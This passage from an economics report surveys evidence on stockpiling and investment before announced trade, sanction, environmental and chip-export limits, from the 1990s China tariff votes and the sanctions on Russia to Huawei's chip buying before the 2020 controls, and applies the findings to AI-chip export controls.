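In his last chapter, Allen compared what exporting countries reported selling with what importing countries reported buying. When the exporting country imposed sanctions, the gap between the two figures changed by about 7 per cent, which he reads as a sign that sellers were hiding shipments. Threats produced no such change. Trade under a threat is still legal, so firms have little reason to misreport it. Customs records from before a cutoff should therefore be more reliable than records from after it.

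### A tariff vote every summer

Yearly data can't show a rush that lasts three months, but one can be studied around the American votes on China's trade status in the 1990s, because importers knew when each threat would lapse. According to Alessandria and colleagues, the president renewed China's low tariffs by 3 July each year, Congress had 60 days to object, and the matter was closed by the end of September. The threat was real in the early years. The House of Representatives passed bills to revoke the low tariffs in 1990, 1991 and 1992, and President Bush vetoed the last of them.

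Revocation would have brought back the tariffs that Congress set in 1930, which were on average ten times as high. The increase would have varied a lot by product, with a median of more than 25 percentage points. Since the rates dated from 1930, lobbying in the 1990s can't explain why some products faced a bigger threat than others.

The researchers used monthly imports of 1,812 product categories from 1991 to 2000. They tested whether imports rose more before the vote for products with a large possible tariff increase than for products with a small one. They then compared the result with European imports from China and American imports from 135 countries whose status was secure, neither of which the vote affected. This comparison removes the effects of seasonal peaks in American demand and of anything common to all Chinese exports, such as the New Year holiday.

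Imports of the median product were 10 per cent higher than usual around August and September and 7 per cent lower in March, while prices did not change. The response depended on how well the product stores, which the researchers judged by how rarely firms shipped it. Imports of products that arrived in a few large consignments a year rose by up to 20 per cent in September, while imports of products that arrived most months rose much less. Imports rose before the date and then dipped, as the stockpiling rule predicts, although no tariff ever came.

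Their model also simulates importers who have a year's notice of a possible 10 per cent tariff and whose goods lose 2.5 per cent of their value a month in storage. These firms order extra stock only in the last two or three months before the tariff might take effect. If they put the chance of the tariff at one half, they enter the month when it might take effect with stocks about 35 per cent higher than normal relative to their sales.

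The evidence for the rush is stronger than the evidence for how likely importers thought a tariff was. The researchers infer that perceived probability by finding the value at which their model reproduces the observed rise, so the estimate depends on their assumptions about storage and ordering costs. Their average estimate was about 6 per cent a year in the 2019 draft, 4.5 per cent in the 2021 version and 3.2 per cent in the published article. The seasonal pattern also partly persisted through 2002, after China had joined the World Trade Organization and the votes had ended, so some of the autumn rush may have been habit.

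The same threat that raised imports in August lowered them over the year as a whole. Ordering early and storing goods costs money, so firms import less. The 2019 draft reports that the inventory model accounts for about half of the annual effect. According to the published article by Alessandria and colleagues, these costs also discourage new firms from entering the market. Since stockpiling before the deadline coincided with lower annual imports, the increases that Afesorgbor and Allen found over long periods are harder to interpret as stockpiling.

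Firms might react to uncertainty about a tariff as well as to its expected level. Alessandria and colleagues separated the two effects by simulating tariffs with the same expected level but different spreads around it. In the draft, the expected level mattered 3.5 times as much as the spread. In the published article, the expected tariff accounted for the whole rush to import, and uncertainty reduced it because importers who may not need the stock have some reason to wait.

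### When buyers expect the terms to improve

Buyers have reason to delay purchases when they expect a limit to loosen, and American importers did so before the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) cut tariffs on Mexican goods in announced steps. Khan and Khederlarian, two of the three researchers on the China study, found that firms ran down their stocks ahead of each cut. Alessandria and colleagues report the short-run elasticity from that work as about 4 to 6, meaning imports moved by 4 to 6 per cent for each 1 per cent of expected change in the tariff-inclusive price.

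A rough calculation puts the China votes on the same scale. A 6 per cent chance of a 25-point tariff increase is an expected increase of 1.5 points. Imports rose by 10 per cent, or 6 to 7 per cent per expected point. This is close to the NAFTA figure, although the NAFTA cuts were certain and the Chinese increase was unlikely. The match is only weak support for the idea that firms respond to the chance of a limit multiplied by its cost, because the 6 per cent came from a model fitted to the same rise in imports, and later estimates of the probability would raise the response per expected point.

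Khan and Khederlarian warn that if importers hold back orders until a tariff cut arrives, comparing trade before and after the cut overstates its effect, because the postponed orders are counted as new trade. Export controls create a similar problem, except that buyers order early instead of late. Shipments rise before a control and dip after it, so a simple before-and-after comparison of chip shipments would make the control look more effective than it was.

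American importers rushed again in early 2025, when President Trump was promising large new tariffs. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, imports of goods and services reached about 420 billion dollars in March and fell to about 350 billion in April, when he announced tariffs on most countries. This swing is far bigger than anything in the China study, but the figures are raw totals with no comparison group. Some of the tariffs had also taken effect by April, so the drop combines the end of the rush with the response to tariffs in force.

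### Russia after February 2022

Trade with Russia moved the other way. Within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the European Union and seven other governments banned many exports to Russia. They also promised to go further if the war continued, without saying which goods would be next. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) studies how this promise affected trade that was still legal. The researchers matched Russian customs records of individual shipments, sorted by ten-digit product code and the country that shipped the goods, to the governments' lists of banned goods. About 87 per cent of the bans, counted by product and country, took effect in March and April 2022. The researchers concentrated on the rest, which governments added over the following twenty months.

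Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in something a policy affected with the change over the same period in something it did not. Suppose Europe has banned pump exports to Russia and Japan has not, and Russia's pump imports have fallen by 60 units from Europe and 30 from Japan. The ban may not explain the whole 30-unit gap, since Russians may be buying less of everything European. If Russia's imports of other goods have fallen by 10 units more from Europe than from Japan, the researcher subtracts those 10 and attributes the remaining 20 to the ban. Egorov and colleagues did the equivalent for more than 8,000 products and 186 countries, using logarithms of the weight shipped.

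The design is "staggered" because the bans started in different months. A standard staggered study measures the fall in each product's trade from the month before its own ban, which would miss any earlier reaction. Egorov and colleagues measured from the pre-war months instead. They first checked whether trade in the goods that governments later banned was already diverging from trade in other goods in 2021 and early 2022, and found no sign of it.

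Shipments of goods that a government would later ban fell by 34 per cent, relative to the comparison goods, while they were still legal. After the ban the fall averaged 47 per cent, so most of the drop came before the ban. Shipments of goods banned in 2023 often began to fall right after the invasion, more than a year before the ban. The researchers looked for a rush to buy directly from the sanctioning countries and found none.

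Firms could guess which bans were coming because governments copied one another. Once one country had banned a product, others usually followed. Egorov and colleagues could therefore study goods that seemed likely to be banned but never were, such as a product on the American list that South Korea did not ban. For products first banned in March 2022, shipments from sanctioning countries that never joined the ban fell by 34 per cent. Shipments from countries that did join later fell by 45 per cent before they joined. By these figures, a threatened ban that was never imposed reduced trade by almost three-quarters as much as the average ban.

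That comparison makes the result look more general than it is. The March products make up only 27 per cent of the observations on threatened goods that stayed legal. The April products make up 59 per cent, and the effect on them disappeared after three months. Products first banned later showed an average fall of about 20 per cent, with wide margins of error in the monthly estimates.

The researchers estimate that the escalation after April 2022 reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion over 2022 and 2023, or about a month and a half of imports at the 2021 rate. Two-thirds of the loss was in goods that were only under threat. The threat reduced imports of each product less than a ban did, but it applied to far more trade. The estimate excludes the first two months of bans, which made up most of the sanctions. It also misses any effect of fear that was the same for all goods, because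 the method can only detect differences between goods.

Egorov and colleagues say it is unclear why trade fell early, but suggest that exporters stopped investing in customers they expected to lose. Their evidence on third countries fits that explanation. Shipments to Russia from eight countries friendly to Moscow, among them China, Turkey and Kazakhstan, rose by 0.26 on the logarithmic scale before anyone had banned the product. That is about 30 per cent, although the paper gives 23, which is the conversion for a fall. Most of the additional goods were made in the sanctioning countries and re-exported. Russian buyers apparently still wanted these goods but could no longer get as many directly, which suggests that the sellers caused the early fall. However, when the researchers estimated all the effects together, with cleaner comparison goods, the extra rerouting mostly lost statistical significance.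 The early fall in direct trade and the fall in trade in goods that stayed legal both remained.

Public anger at the war, which led many Western companies to leave Russia, is harder to rule out as an explanation. The method removes the effect of any boycott that hit all of a country's goods equally, but not of one that was strongest for the goods that governments went on to ban. A machinery maker that left out of embarrassment would look the same in the data as one that left because it expected a ban. However, the early fall grew larger for later bans, while the fall in goods that stayed legal grew smaller, which is what we would expect if firms were getting better at predicting the lists. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, since governments did not choose the order of their bans at random.

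### Why the signs differ

Much of the clash between these findings goes away once we compare the situations of the firms involved.

| Study | Threat | Who bore the main risk | Date known in advance? | Trade while the threat lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alessandria and colleagues | Higher US tariffs on Chinese goods | Importer | Yes, every summer | Up 10% before the vote, down 7% after it |
| Afesorgbor | Sanctions of many kinds, 1960–2009 | Varied | Varied | Up |
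| Allen | Sanctions of many kinds, 1950–2005 | Varied | Varied | Up 43% when the exporter made the threat; fragile |
| Egorov and colleagues | Further export bans on Russia | Exporter and importer | No | Down 34% before the ban |

In the China votes, American importers would have borne the cost of a tariff, so they had reason to buy early, and their Chinese suppliers lost nothing by shipping in July instead of October. An exporter to Russia in late 2022, however, risked not being paid, having to abandon a customer halfway through a contract, and attracting its own government's attention. A buyer's wish to stock up has little effect when the seller would rather leave the market.

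How well the goods can be stored also matters, as the comparison between rarely and frequently shipped products showed. Buying ahead works better for goods that need no further support than for equipment that needs spare parts, software updates and visits from the maker's engineers, because stockpiled machines lose much of their use if the maker stops supporting them.

Importers had a deadline in the votes, and their orders bunched in the months before it. The threats against Russia had no deadline, so an importer who wanted to be safe would have had to pay to hold extra stock indefinitely. A careful exporter, with no date to work toward, had a reason to start winding down at once. That is consistent with the immediate decline in trade in goods that governments did not ban until 2023.

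Fear for their reputation, like fear of legal penalties, makes sellers more cautious, and it can affect trade well beyond the goods a government names. CEFAU, a business-economics research centre at Aarhus University, describes evidence of this from Danish exporters. Almost all the trade sanctions in the period it covers targeted particular sectors or products, yet they also affected exports by firms they did not directly cover. Those sanctions were in force, so the Danish evidence helps show how widely sellers' caution spreads but is of little use for judging how early it starts.

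The perceived likelihood of restrictions also differed. Importers in the 1990s thought a tariff increase unlikely, and an unlikely tariff justifies holding a few weeks of extra stock but not changing the business. In Russia's case, governments had already banned thousands of products and were openly promising to ban more. A seller who thinks a market will probably close has little reason to hire staff for it or renew a distributor's contract.

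### What advanced chips have in common with each case

A Chinese company buying AI chips is in much the same position as American importers in the 1990s. It bears the loss if the limit takes effect, it can store what it buys, and it knows the date from a published rule. Its loss would be larger, though, because an importer who failed to beat the tariff could still buy the goods at a higher price, while a buyer cut off by an export control can't lawfully buy them at any price. We should therefore expect a bigger rush than the 10 per cent in the China study, if suppliers can ship enough. Prices are also less likely to stay flat, because makers of scarce chips and memory may be unable to fill extra orders at the old price, which Chinese factories could do in the 1990s.

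The supplier's position is closer to that of the exporter to Russia, because an export control punishes the seller. But selling chips to China has not brought Western companies the public anger that selling to Russia did in 2022, and the American government's stated policy is for firms to keep selling less advanced chips there. The supplier's main worry is its standing with the officials who grant its licences. This should make it much more cautious about doubtful customers than about large, well-known ones with a clear legal right to buy.

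When a rule on advanced chips has a published compliance date, the tariff case is the better guide to trade before that date. Direct shipments to established Chinese buyers should rise, mostly in the last months, and dip afterwards even if officials withdraw the rule. A leak or undated hint aimed at a type of customer is more like the threat against Russia. Sales to those customers should start falling at the first report and could stay low even if no rule ever covers them. Subsidiaries, distributors and data-centre companies in third countries whose owners are hard to trace are the most likely to lose supplies this way. They are also the natural route for rerouted chips, so they may face more demand from China and more suspicion from suppliers at the same time.

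These averages cover thousands of products and many firms, so one company's decision hardly changes them. AI chips and their memory come from only a few suppliers. If one of them decides to ship everything it can before a deadline, or to drop a group of customers after a call from US officials, that decision is the market response. The trade studies help predict the direction of such a company's response, but not its size to within a factor of two.

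## Studies of investment: building or holding back before a policy takes effect

The importers and exporters in the trade studies could change an order within weeks. A power station or chip factory takes years to plan and build and then runs for decades, and research takes years to produce anything a company can sell. Few investors can complete a project before a deadline four months away, but a threat that lasts for years can change which projects companies start. The best evidence comes from environmental policy, because governments often pass environmental laws long before companies have to obey them. The chip industry provides two rougher cases, the American tariff threats of 2025 and 2026 and China's drive to make its own chips after the scares of 2018 and 2019.

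### Coal before the Acid Rain Program

The US Acid Rain Program became law in November 1990, and its first phase began in January 1995. From then on, 263 of the country's oldest and dirtiest coal-burning generating units needed an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. This would make high-sulphur coal harder to sell, so the green paradox predicts that mine owners would rush to sell it beforehand. In *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) looked for this rush in monthly records of coal deliveries to American power stations from 1986 to 1994. If the theory was right, coal should have become cheaper, and power stations should have burned more of it and chosen dirtier grades.

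Coal was about 9 per cent cheaper in 1990–92 than in 1987–89 on the spot market, where power stations buy single loads without long contracts, after allowing for the coal's quality, transport costs and the price of natural gas. The discount for each unit of sulphur also grew by about 40 per cent. But the 9 per cent estimate compares different years without a comparison group, so the recession that began in the summer of 1990 could account for some of the fall. The price was also back above its 1987–89 average by 1994, before any station had to comply. The researchers link the recovery to a seven-month miners' strike in 1993, but the strike explains the 1994 price less well than the 1993 price.

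The cheaper coal hardly changed how much the stations burned. Di Maria and colleagues compared stations that faced the 1995 deadline with others in the same states, using difference-in-differences, as Egorov and colleagues did for Russian imports. On average, the two groups' purchases moved together. But stations that bought more than 40 per cent of their coal on the spot market increased their purchases by about 14 to 17 per cent relative to other stations with the same deadline.

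The prediction about dirtier coal was wrong. Stations facing the deadline still bought dirtier coal on average than the comparison group, but the gap in sulphur content narrowed from 1991 onward for spot-market purchases and from 1993 onward for purchases as a whole. Several of these stations renegotiated long-term contracts to get coal with less sulphur. The shift was larger in states where the utility regulator had to approve each station's compliance plan in advance. The announcement is the best explanation for this early switch, because the law did not bind until 1995 and the comparison stations did not change in the same way. Owners had little reason to doubt a limit that Congress had already enacted with a fixed date.

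Di Maria and colleagues explain why so few stations took advantage of the lower price. Contracts with mines lasted about ten years on average, and most stations in the sample already ran close to full capacity. Enlarging an old station to profit from four years of cheap coal made no sense. A company that can buy extra AI chips before a cutoff has the same difficulty if it lacks the buildings and electricity to run them.

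### A climate bill that never passed

Unlike the acid rain law, the Waxman–Markey climate bill never took effect, so enforcement can't explain what markets did while Congress debated it. The House passed the bill in June 2009, and the Senate spent the following months on a similar bill that would have capped greenhouse gas emissions from 2013. In April 2010 Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator who had helped draft the Senate version, withdrew his support the weekend before its sponsors were due to unveil it, and the effort collapsed.

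If the threat of a cap had led coal owners to sell early, coal prices should have risen when the threat receded. Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, tested this with coal futures, contracts to buy coal at an agreed price on a later date. Their price rose when the Senate effort broke down, by $1.30 per short ton in his 2013 working paper. He attributes the rise to an increase in coal storage, and estimates that the legislative process may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions before April 2010, roughly 0.2 per cent of annual US emissions. In the working paper, he argued that the bill would have reduced total emissions if it had passed. Because it failed, nothing offset the extra emissions produced while companies expected it.

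This result rests on a single event, Graham's withdrawal, which happened in the same week as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, point out that the spill makes it hard to isolate the withdrawal's effect on fuel prices. They also doubt that the news reached the market on the Monday, because the implied chance of a climate law on Intrade, a website where people bet on political events, fell by five points on the Saturday and five on the Sunday, then recovered almost five on the Monday.

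Norman and Schlenker used those bets to track expectations from May 2009 to December 2010. They compared each day's change in the odds of passage with the change in the price of oil futures running up to two years ahead, after removing the effect of stock market movements. A shift from certain failure to certain passage was associated with a 3.44 per cent fall in oil futures prices. On the 26 days when the odds moved by at least five points, mostly after political news, the estimated fall was 7.08 per cent.

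They also checked whether traders were simply expecting a climate law to slow the economy. Copper and aluminium prices normally move with the stock market much as oil does, yet neither metal reacted to the odds. Oil prices also showed no related movement the day before the odds changed, as they might have if oil had been driving the betting.

Lemoine had avoided betting markets, arguing that few people traded on them and that those who did might be watching energy prices. Both measures of expectations are imperfect, but the two studies found effects in the same direction using different measures and different fuels.

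The bill's odds of passing never rose above 57 per cent, so even at the peak it would have lowered oil prices by only about 2 per cent on the average estimate. Norman and Schlenker conclude that its passage would have raised world oil consumption by 2 per cent at once, although their earlier abstract gave 2 to 4 per cent. This increase is close to the price fall multiplied by 0.59, the response of demand to price in their theoretical model. It therefore seems to depend on an assumption about consumers, whereas they measured the price fall.

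Futures prices reflect traders' expectations, which can differ from what companies build. The closest evidence on building is Merrill's 2018 study, which Norman and Schlenker describe in their review of earlier work. Merrill found that oil and gas firms sped up their investment in wells after climate bills came out of committee in Congress. A well keeps producing once it is drilled, so companies can drill early to get ahead of a future limit. But the study compared investment before and after a single shock. Norman and Schlenker warn that studies of this kind may have the causation backwards, since a bill may pass more easily when a fuel is already losing importance.

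### Power stations with decades to run

An owner of existing wells or mines who expects a carbon price gains by selling fuel sooner. An investor deciding whether to build a new coal-fired power station has a reason to hold back, because the station must earn back its cost over decades and a later carbon price would reduce those earnings. *Divestment prevails over the green paradox when anticipating strong future climate policies* (Bauer, McGlade and colleagues, 2018) simulates both reactions in two computer models of the energy system and the economy. For a wide range of future climate policies, the decline in coal investment outweighed the rush to sell fuel, so emissions in the simulations fell before the policies began.

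*Paris Agreement Triggers Divestment from Coal*, a notice from the United Nations climate secretariat (UNFCCC), describes simulations in which investors start to leave coal power about ten years before governments introduce carbon pricing. Their early exit lowers simulated emissions by 5 to 20 per cent, depending on how strict the coming policy is.

Those figures come from models, and nobody has observed a response this large. The most important assumption, one of several listed by IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, is that investors believe policymakers will do what they announce. In effect, this sets q, the perceived chance of enforcement, at 100 per cent. The models therefore can't be used to estimate how much a 30 per cent chance of carbon pricing would deter a builder, though in the build-or-wait example a 3 per cent chance was enough to deter building.

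The models also assume that carbon prices are the same everywhere, but limits on chips usually differ by country. When the Diffusion Rule set caps for some countries and exempted others, a cloud company worried about a capped country could build in an exempt one instead. Construction might then move without falling in total, whereas a coal investor cannot avoid a worldwide carbon price by building elsewhere.

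The coal studies suggest that the response depends largely on the age of the equipment. Owners of old stations had already paid for them and could only adjust what they burned, and four years was too short to justify building more. Investors in new stations look much further ahead, so a credible limit ten years away can stop them from building. A data centre falls between the two, because its chips go out of date within a few years while the building and its power connection last far longer. A limit expected in three years might therefore have little effect on the chips a company installs now but a considerable effect on where it builds.

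### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Companies can also respond to an expected limit by looking for a substitute. In 1987 a group of high-income countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which originally required them to halve their production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, by 1998. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban and covered more chemicals.

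Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, counted how often American patents and scientific articles mentioned 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. She compared them with molecules that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Work on the substitutes was rare and steady before the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Afterwards, patents on them increased by 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and articles by 500 per cent.

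The size of the increase depends heavily on the method. Dugoua also compared the substitutes with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the other molecules chosen to match the substitutes' earlier history. With this method, she found increases of about 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles. Both methods show a large increase, but the first implies five times as many patents and the second about 2.35 times as many.

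She argues that companies respond when governments sign an agreement, even before it becomes domestic law, if they believe it will be binding. The Montreal Protocol gave companies reason to believe this. Countries that joined would restrict trade in CFCs with those that stayed out, and they threatened to ban products made using CFCs, so a company could not expect to avoid the rules by moving production. Its competitors would also face the same costs.

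The timing does not fully separate the effect of signing the Protocol from the effects of later events. The rise first becomes statistically clear in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles. Dugoua reasonably attributes the delay to the time needed to turn research into a patent application or article. But scientists had concluded in March 1988 that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the Protocol entered into force in January 1989. Governments then tightened the targets in 1990, so a company that filed a patent in 1991 was responding to a stricter limit than the one countries had signed in 1987.

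Some of the research is also older than the treaty. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that DuPont, then the largest producer of CFCs, identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that DuPont's commercial interests, the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation helped shape the international rules. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and limits on them would open a market for more expensive chemicals. On this account, the limit was as much a result of the prospect of a substitute as a cause of its development.

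Dugoua tested the stronger version of this objection, that companies had already solved the problem and kept the answer secret until the agreement. If so, patents should have jumped immediately after the signing as companies rushed to protect what they knew, but they rose gradually. She adds that chemists had known the candidate molecules for decades, but still had to test their toxicity and adapt each one to refrigerators, foams and other uses. Patents on molecules that were not used in consumer appliances rose about as much, which makes pressure from shoppers an unlikely cause.

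The evidence suggests that earlier regulation and commercial interest started the search, the 1987 agreement greatly expanded it, and the later amendments probably kept it growing. Dugoua's method can show that the whole sequence mattered, but not how much patents would have risen if governments had signed the agreement and then abandoned it.

### American chip tariffs: pledges and money spent

Within days of returning to office in January 2025, President Trump spoke of putting tariffs on foreign-made chips. In April the Commerce Department opened an investigation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. In August Trump said the rate would be about 100 per cent, but that companies building in the United States, or committed to doing so, would be exempt. He did not impose the broad tariff that year. In January 2026 he imposed a 25 per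 cent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, with exemptions that included chips for American data centres, and left wider tariffs for later.

Companies meanwhile announced enormous investments. The table compares the chipmakers' headline figures with plans that they had made public before 2025.

| Company | Total announced in 2025 | Plans already public | New part |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | 165 billion dollars, March | 65 billion, by April 2024 | 100 billion |
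| Micron | 200 billion, June | About 170 billion, by its own account | 30 billion |
| Texas Instruments | 60 billion, June | At least 41 billion: Texas in 2021, Utah in 2023 | At most 19 billion |
| GlobalFoundries | 16 billion, June | 13 billion | 3 billion |

The three American companies announced 276 billion dollars, but at most 52 billion of that, about a fifth, was new. Much of the rest dated from 2021 to 2024, when companies were responding to a worldwide chip shortage and to the CHIPS Act of 2022, which offered grants and a 25 per cent tax credit for American chip factories. The tariff threat can't have caused these earlier plans, though it may have kept companies from dropping some of them.

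Apple's pledge is harder to interpret. In 2021 Apple promised to spend 430 billion dollars in the United States over five years, or 86 billion a year. In February 2025 it promised 500 billion over four years, and in August, on the day Trump announced the exemption, it raised that to 600 billion, or 150 billion a year. But the total includes purchases from suppliers, wages, data centres and television production, and a company of Apple's size would have spent much of the money anyway.

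TSMC is the exception, and it had the most to lose, since it made nearly all its advanced chips in Taiwan. Its extra 100 billion dollars was a new commitment to build three more factories, two packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona. The tariff threat is an obvious explanation. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said demand from American customers drove the decision. Both explanations are plausible and fit the timing, since the pledge came during a boom in orders for AI chips.

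Spending is a slower but more reliable measure of investment than pledges. According to the Census Bureau, construction spending on American factories of all kinds roughly tripled between early 2021 and the middle of 2024, to an annual rate of about 240 billion dollars. It then declined during 2025, the year of the largest pledges. The figures leave out machinery, which accounts for most of the cost of a chip factory, and new projects take time to reach the building stage. Still, the construction surge came before the tariff threat, and the threat did not produce a second surge that year.

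TSMC's capital spending rose from about $30 billion in 2024 to about $41 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year. These amounts cover all its factories, most of them in Taiwan, and the company linked the increase to demand for AI chips. Its clearest spending on the new Arizona plans was much smaller, about $197 million in January 2026 for some 900 acres near its existing site there. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. At that pace, a factory pledged in March 2025 would open around the end of the decade.

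The exemption also rewarded promises to build more than construction itself. If a commitment to build is enough to avoid a 100 per cent tariff, a company gains by announcing a project even if it thinks the tariff unlikely, since it can slow or shrink the project later, though Trump threatened to collect the unpaid duties from companies that failed to build. The January 2026 trade agreement with Taiwan tied the benefit more closely to construction. A Taiwanese company building chip capacity in the United States could import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity free of the Section 232 tariff during construction, and 1.5 times its new capacity afterwards. In return, Taiwanese firms were to invest 250 billion dollars, but the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, counted TSMC's 100 billion from the previous year towards that total.

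A tax credit also makes later spending difficult to attribute. In July 2025 Congress raised the credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 per cent, for projects that begin construction before the end of 2026. Any rush to break ground in 2026 would probably owe more to this legal deadline than to a tariff with no settled date or rate. The tariff threat explains some of the pledges, especially their timing and the way companies presented them, and it may explain a good part of TSMC's expansion. Subsidies and demand for AI chips better explain the money that companies had spent by early 2026.

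### Chinese chips after ZTE and Huawei

When a country fears losing access to foreign chips, making its own is like developing a replacement for CFCs. But the governments behind the Montreal Protocol wanted substitutes, while Chinese substitutes weaken an American export control. If a threat alone can start that investment, the United States faces some of the drawbacks of a control even if it never imposes one.

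China was already investing heavily in its chip industry. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015 set targets for domestic production. In early March 2018, the press reported that officials were seeking up to about 200 billion yuan for a second fund.

Six weeks later, in April 2018, the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. The department lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty. The ban was an enforced control for ZTE, but it worked as a threat to every other Chinese company that depended on American chips, because they had seen what might happen to them.

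The second fund opened in October 2019 with 204 billion yuan, which matches the plan reported before the ZTE ban. Its size is therefore poor evidence that China was responding to the scares, though the ban may have made the money easier to raise or changed how managers spent it.

Huawei's behaviour is more informative because the stages are easier to date. Canadian police arrested the company's chief financial officer at American request in December 2018, and the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Temporary licences allowed some business to continue until August 2020. In May 2020, a more damaging rule restricted chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. Huawei was therefore under threat for about a year after the ZTE ban, and under partial controls for another year.

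Some of its preparations clearly came first. In April 2019, a few weeks before the listing, Huawei founded an investment company, Hubble, which went on to buy stakes in dozens of Chinese chip firms. The day after the listing, the head of its chip design unit, HiSilicon, told staff that the company had spent years developing backup chips in case American ones became unavailable. Huawei had an interest in sounding well prepared, but nobody can design a range of chips in a day. Its research spending rose by 13 per cent in 2018 and 30 per cent in 2019, to about 132 billion yuan. The 2019 figure covers more than seven months after the listing, so it reflects the control as well as the fear of one. (Huawei also stockpiled foreign chips, which is a matter for the shipment records.)

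By contrast, the threat brought no visible increase in capital spending at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which spent about 2.5 billion dollars in 2017, 1.8 billion in 2018 and 2 billion in 2019. SMIC planned to spend just over 3 billion in 2020, then raised the plan to 4.3 billion in May and 6.7 billion in August. Over the same months, state funds put 2.25 billion dollars into its most advanced plant, SMIC raised about 53 billion yuan by selling shares in Shanghai, and the government offered tax holidays of up to ten years to makers of advanced chips. These 2020 changes all came after Huawei's listing, and most came with or after the tighter rule of May 2020.

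Enforcement soon limited SMIC's investment as well as encouraging it. In November 2020 the company cut its 2020 investment plan to 5.9 billion dollars because American restrictions had delayed its equipment, and it spent about 5.7 billion. Demand for chips was also surging worldwide during the pandemic, and chipmakers elsewhere were expanding too. There is no comparison group to separate the effect of that demand from the effect of the controls, so the jump in SMIC's spending between 2019 and 2020 can't be used to estimate either.

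The sequence nevertheless suggests that the threat of controls and the controls themselves prompted different kinds of investment. Under the threat, a company that could itself be cut off paid for designs and stakes in suppliers, which are fairly cheap and useful even if no ban comes. SMIC increased its spending on factories only after the United States had imposed real limits on a major Chinese customer, when Beijing was supplying more of the money and domestic buyers could no longer count on foreign chips. This fits the theory of irreversible investment. A factory is a large bet that foreign chips will stay out of reach, and Huawei could still buy them until May 2019.

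## Shipment records: buying tools, memory and AI chips before controls on China

Purchases made ahead of a control usually appear in customs records and the supplier's accounts, so stockpiling is easier to date than a decision to invest. Since 2018, Chinese buyers have had several chances to buy before an American control took effect, or a Dutch or Japanese one that Washington was pressing for. Working out what they would have bought anyway is harder, because most of these episodes took place while demand for AI chips was growing worldwide and Beijing was paying for new chip factories.

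### Huawei before the 2020 cutoff

Huawei was large enough to move trade statistics by itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Huawei's Chip Stockpiling Bring China's 2018 Trade Surplus Down* cites an analyst's estimate that the company normally accounted for 8 to 9 per cent of world chip demand. It also cites reports that Huawei stockpiled between three months' and a year's worth of chips in the second half of 2018, after the ZTE ban but mostly before the arrest of Huawei's chief financial officer in December. Thurrott's *Huawei's Plan for the U.S. Blacklisting?* relays a later Nikkei report, whose sources said that the stockpiling began at the end of 2018 and that Huawei held enough essential American parts for one and a half to two years.

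The same article puts Huawei's spending on the effort in 2019 at 23.45 billion dollars, which is too high. That sum, about 167 billion yuan, was the value of Huawei's entire inventory at the end of 2019. A year earlier it was worth about 97 billion yuan, so the increase was closer to 10 billion dollars.

The rule that cut Huawei off from its main chipmaker, Taiwan's TSMC, took effect on 15 May 2020. Technology's Legal Edge's *Commerce Department Targets Huawei with Additional Export Control Restrictions* (2020) explains that the rule allowed 120 days, until 14 September, for goods already in production. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May, so the grace period helped only with orders Huawei had already placed. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei Focuses on Semiconductor Stockpiling During US Sanctions Grace Period* cites Taiwanese reports of a $700 million order that reached TSMC just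 before the announcement.

TSMC's sales to China rose by about a fifth between the second and third quarters of 2020, from 65 billion to 78 billion Taiwan dollars. Its total revenue grew by 14.7 per cent over the same period, so only a small part of the increase was specific to China, whose share of revenue rose from 21 to 22 per cent. Once the cutoff took effect, China's quarterly share fell to about 6 per cent. S&P Global reports that North America's share rose to 73 per cent in that quarter, from 59 per cent a year before, so TSMC had other buyers for the capacity.

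Taiwan's trade figures show a larger surge, concentrated in the last weeks before the controls. Chip exports reached 11.3 billion dollars in August 2020, up 20.4 per cent, or about 1.9 billion dollars, from a year earlier (Taipei Times, 2020). Taiwan's finance ministry estimated that Huawei's rush was worth 1.5 to 2 billion dollars to Taiwanese suppliers, which would explain most of the increase, according to Gulf Today's *Taiwan exports rise 8.3 per cent to hit $31.17 billion in August* (2020). Total exports rose again in September, by 9.4 per cent, but the ministry credited the start of the peak season for electronics as well as Huawei's buying, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei's stockpiling of chips drives up Taiwan exports for second consecutive month*.

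PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind* reports that TSMC delivered 8.8 million of the 15 million phone chips that Huawei had ordered on TSMC's newest production process. Huawei did better with the chips for its 5G base stations. TSMC began raising output of these in late 2019, months before the U.S. export rule change, and shipped more than two million by the cutoff, according to people quoted in TechCentral's *Huawei outhustles Trump by stockpiling 5G chips* (2020). The difference fits the stockpiling example, in which a buyer facing a limited supplier needs to start early.

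### Chip-making tools in 2023 and 2024

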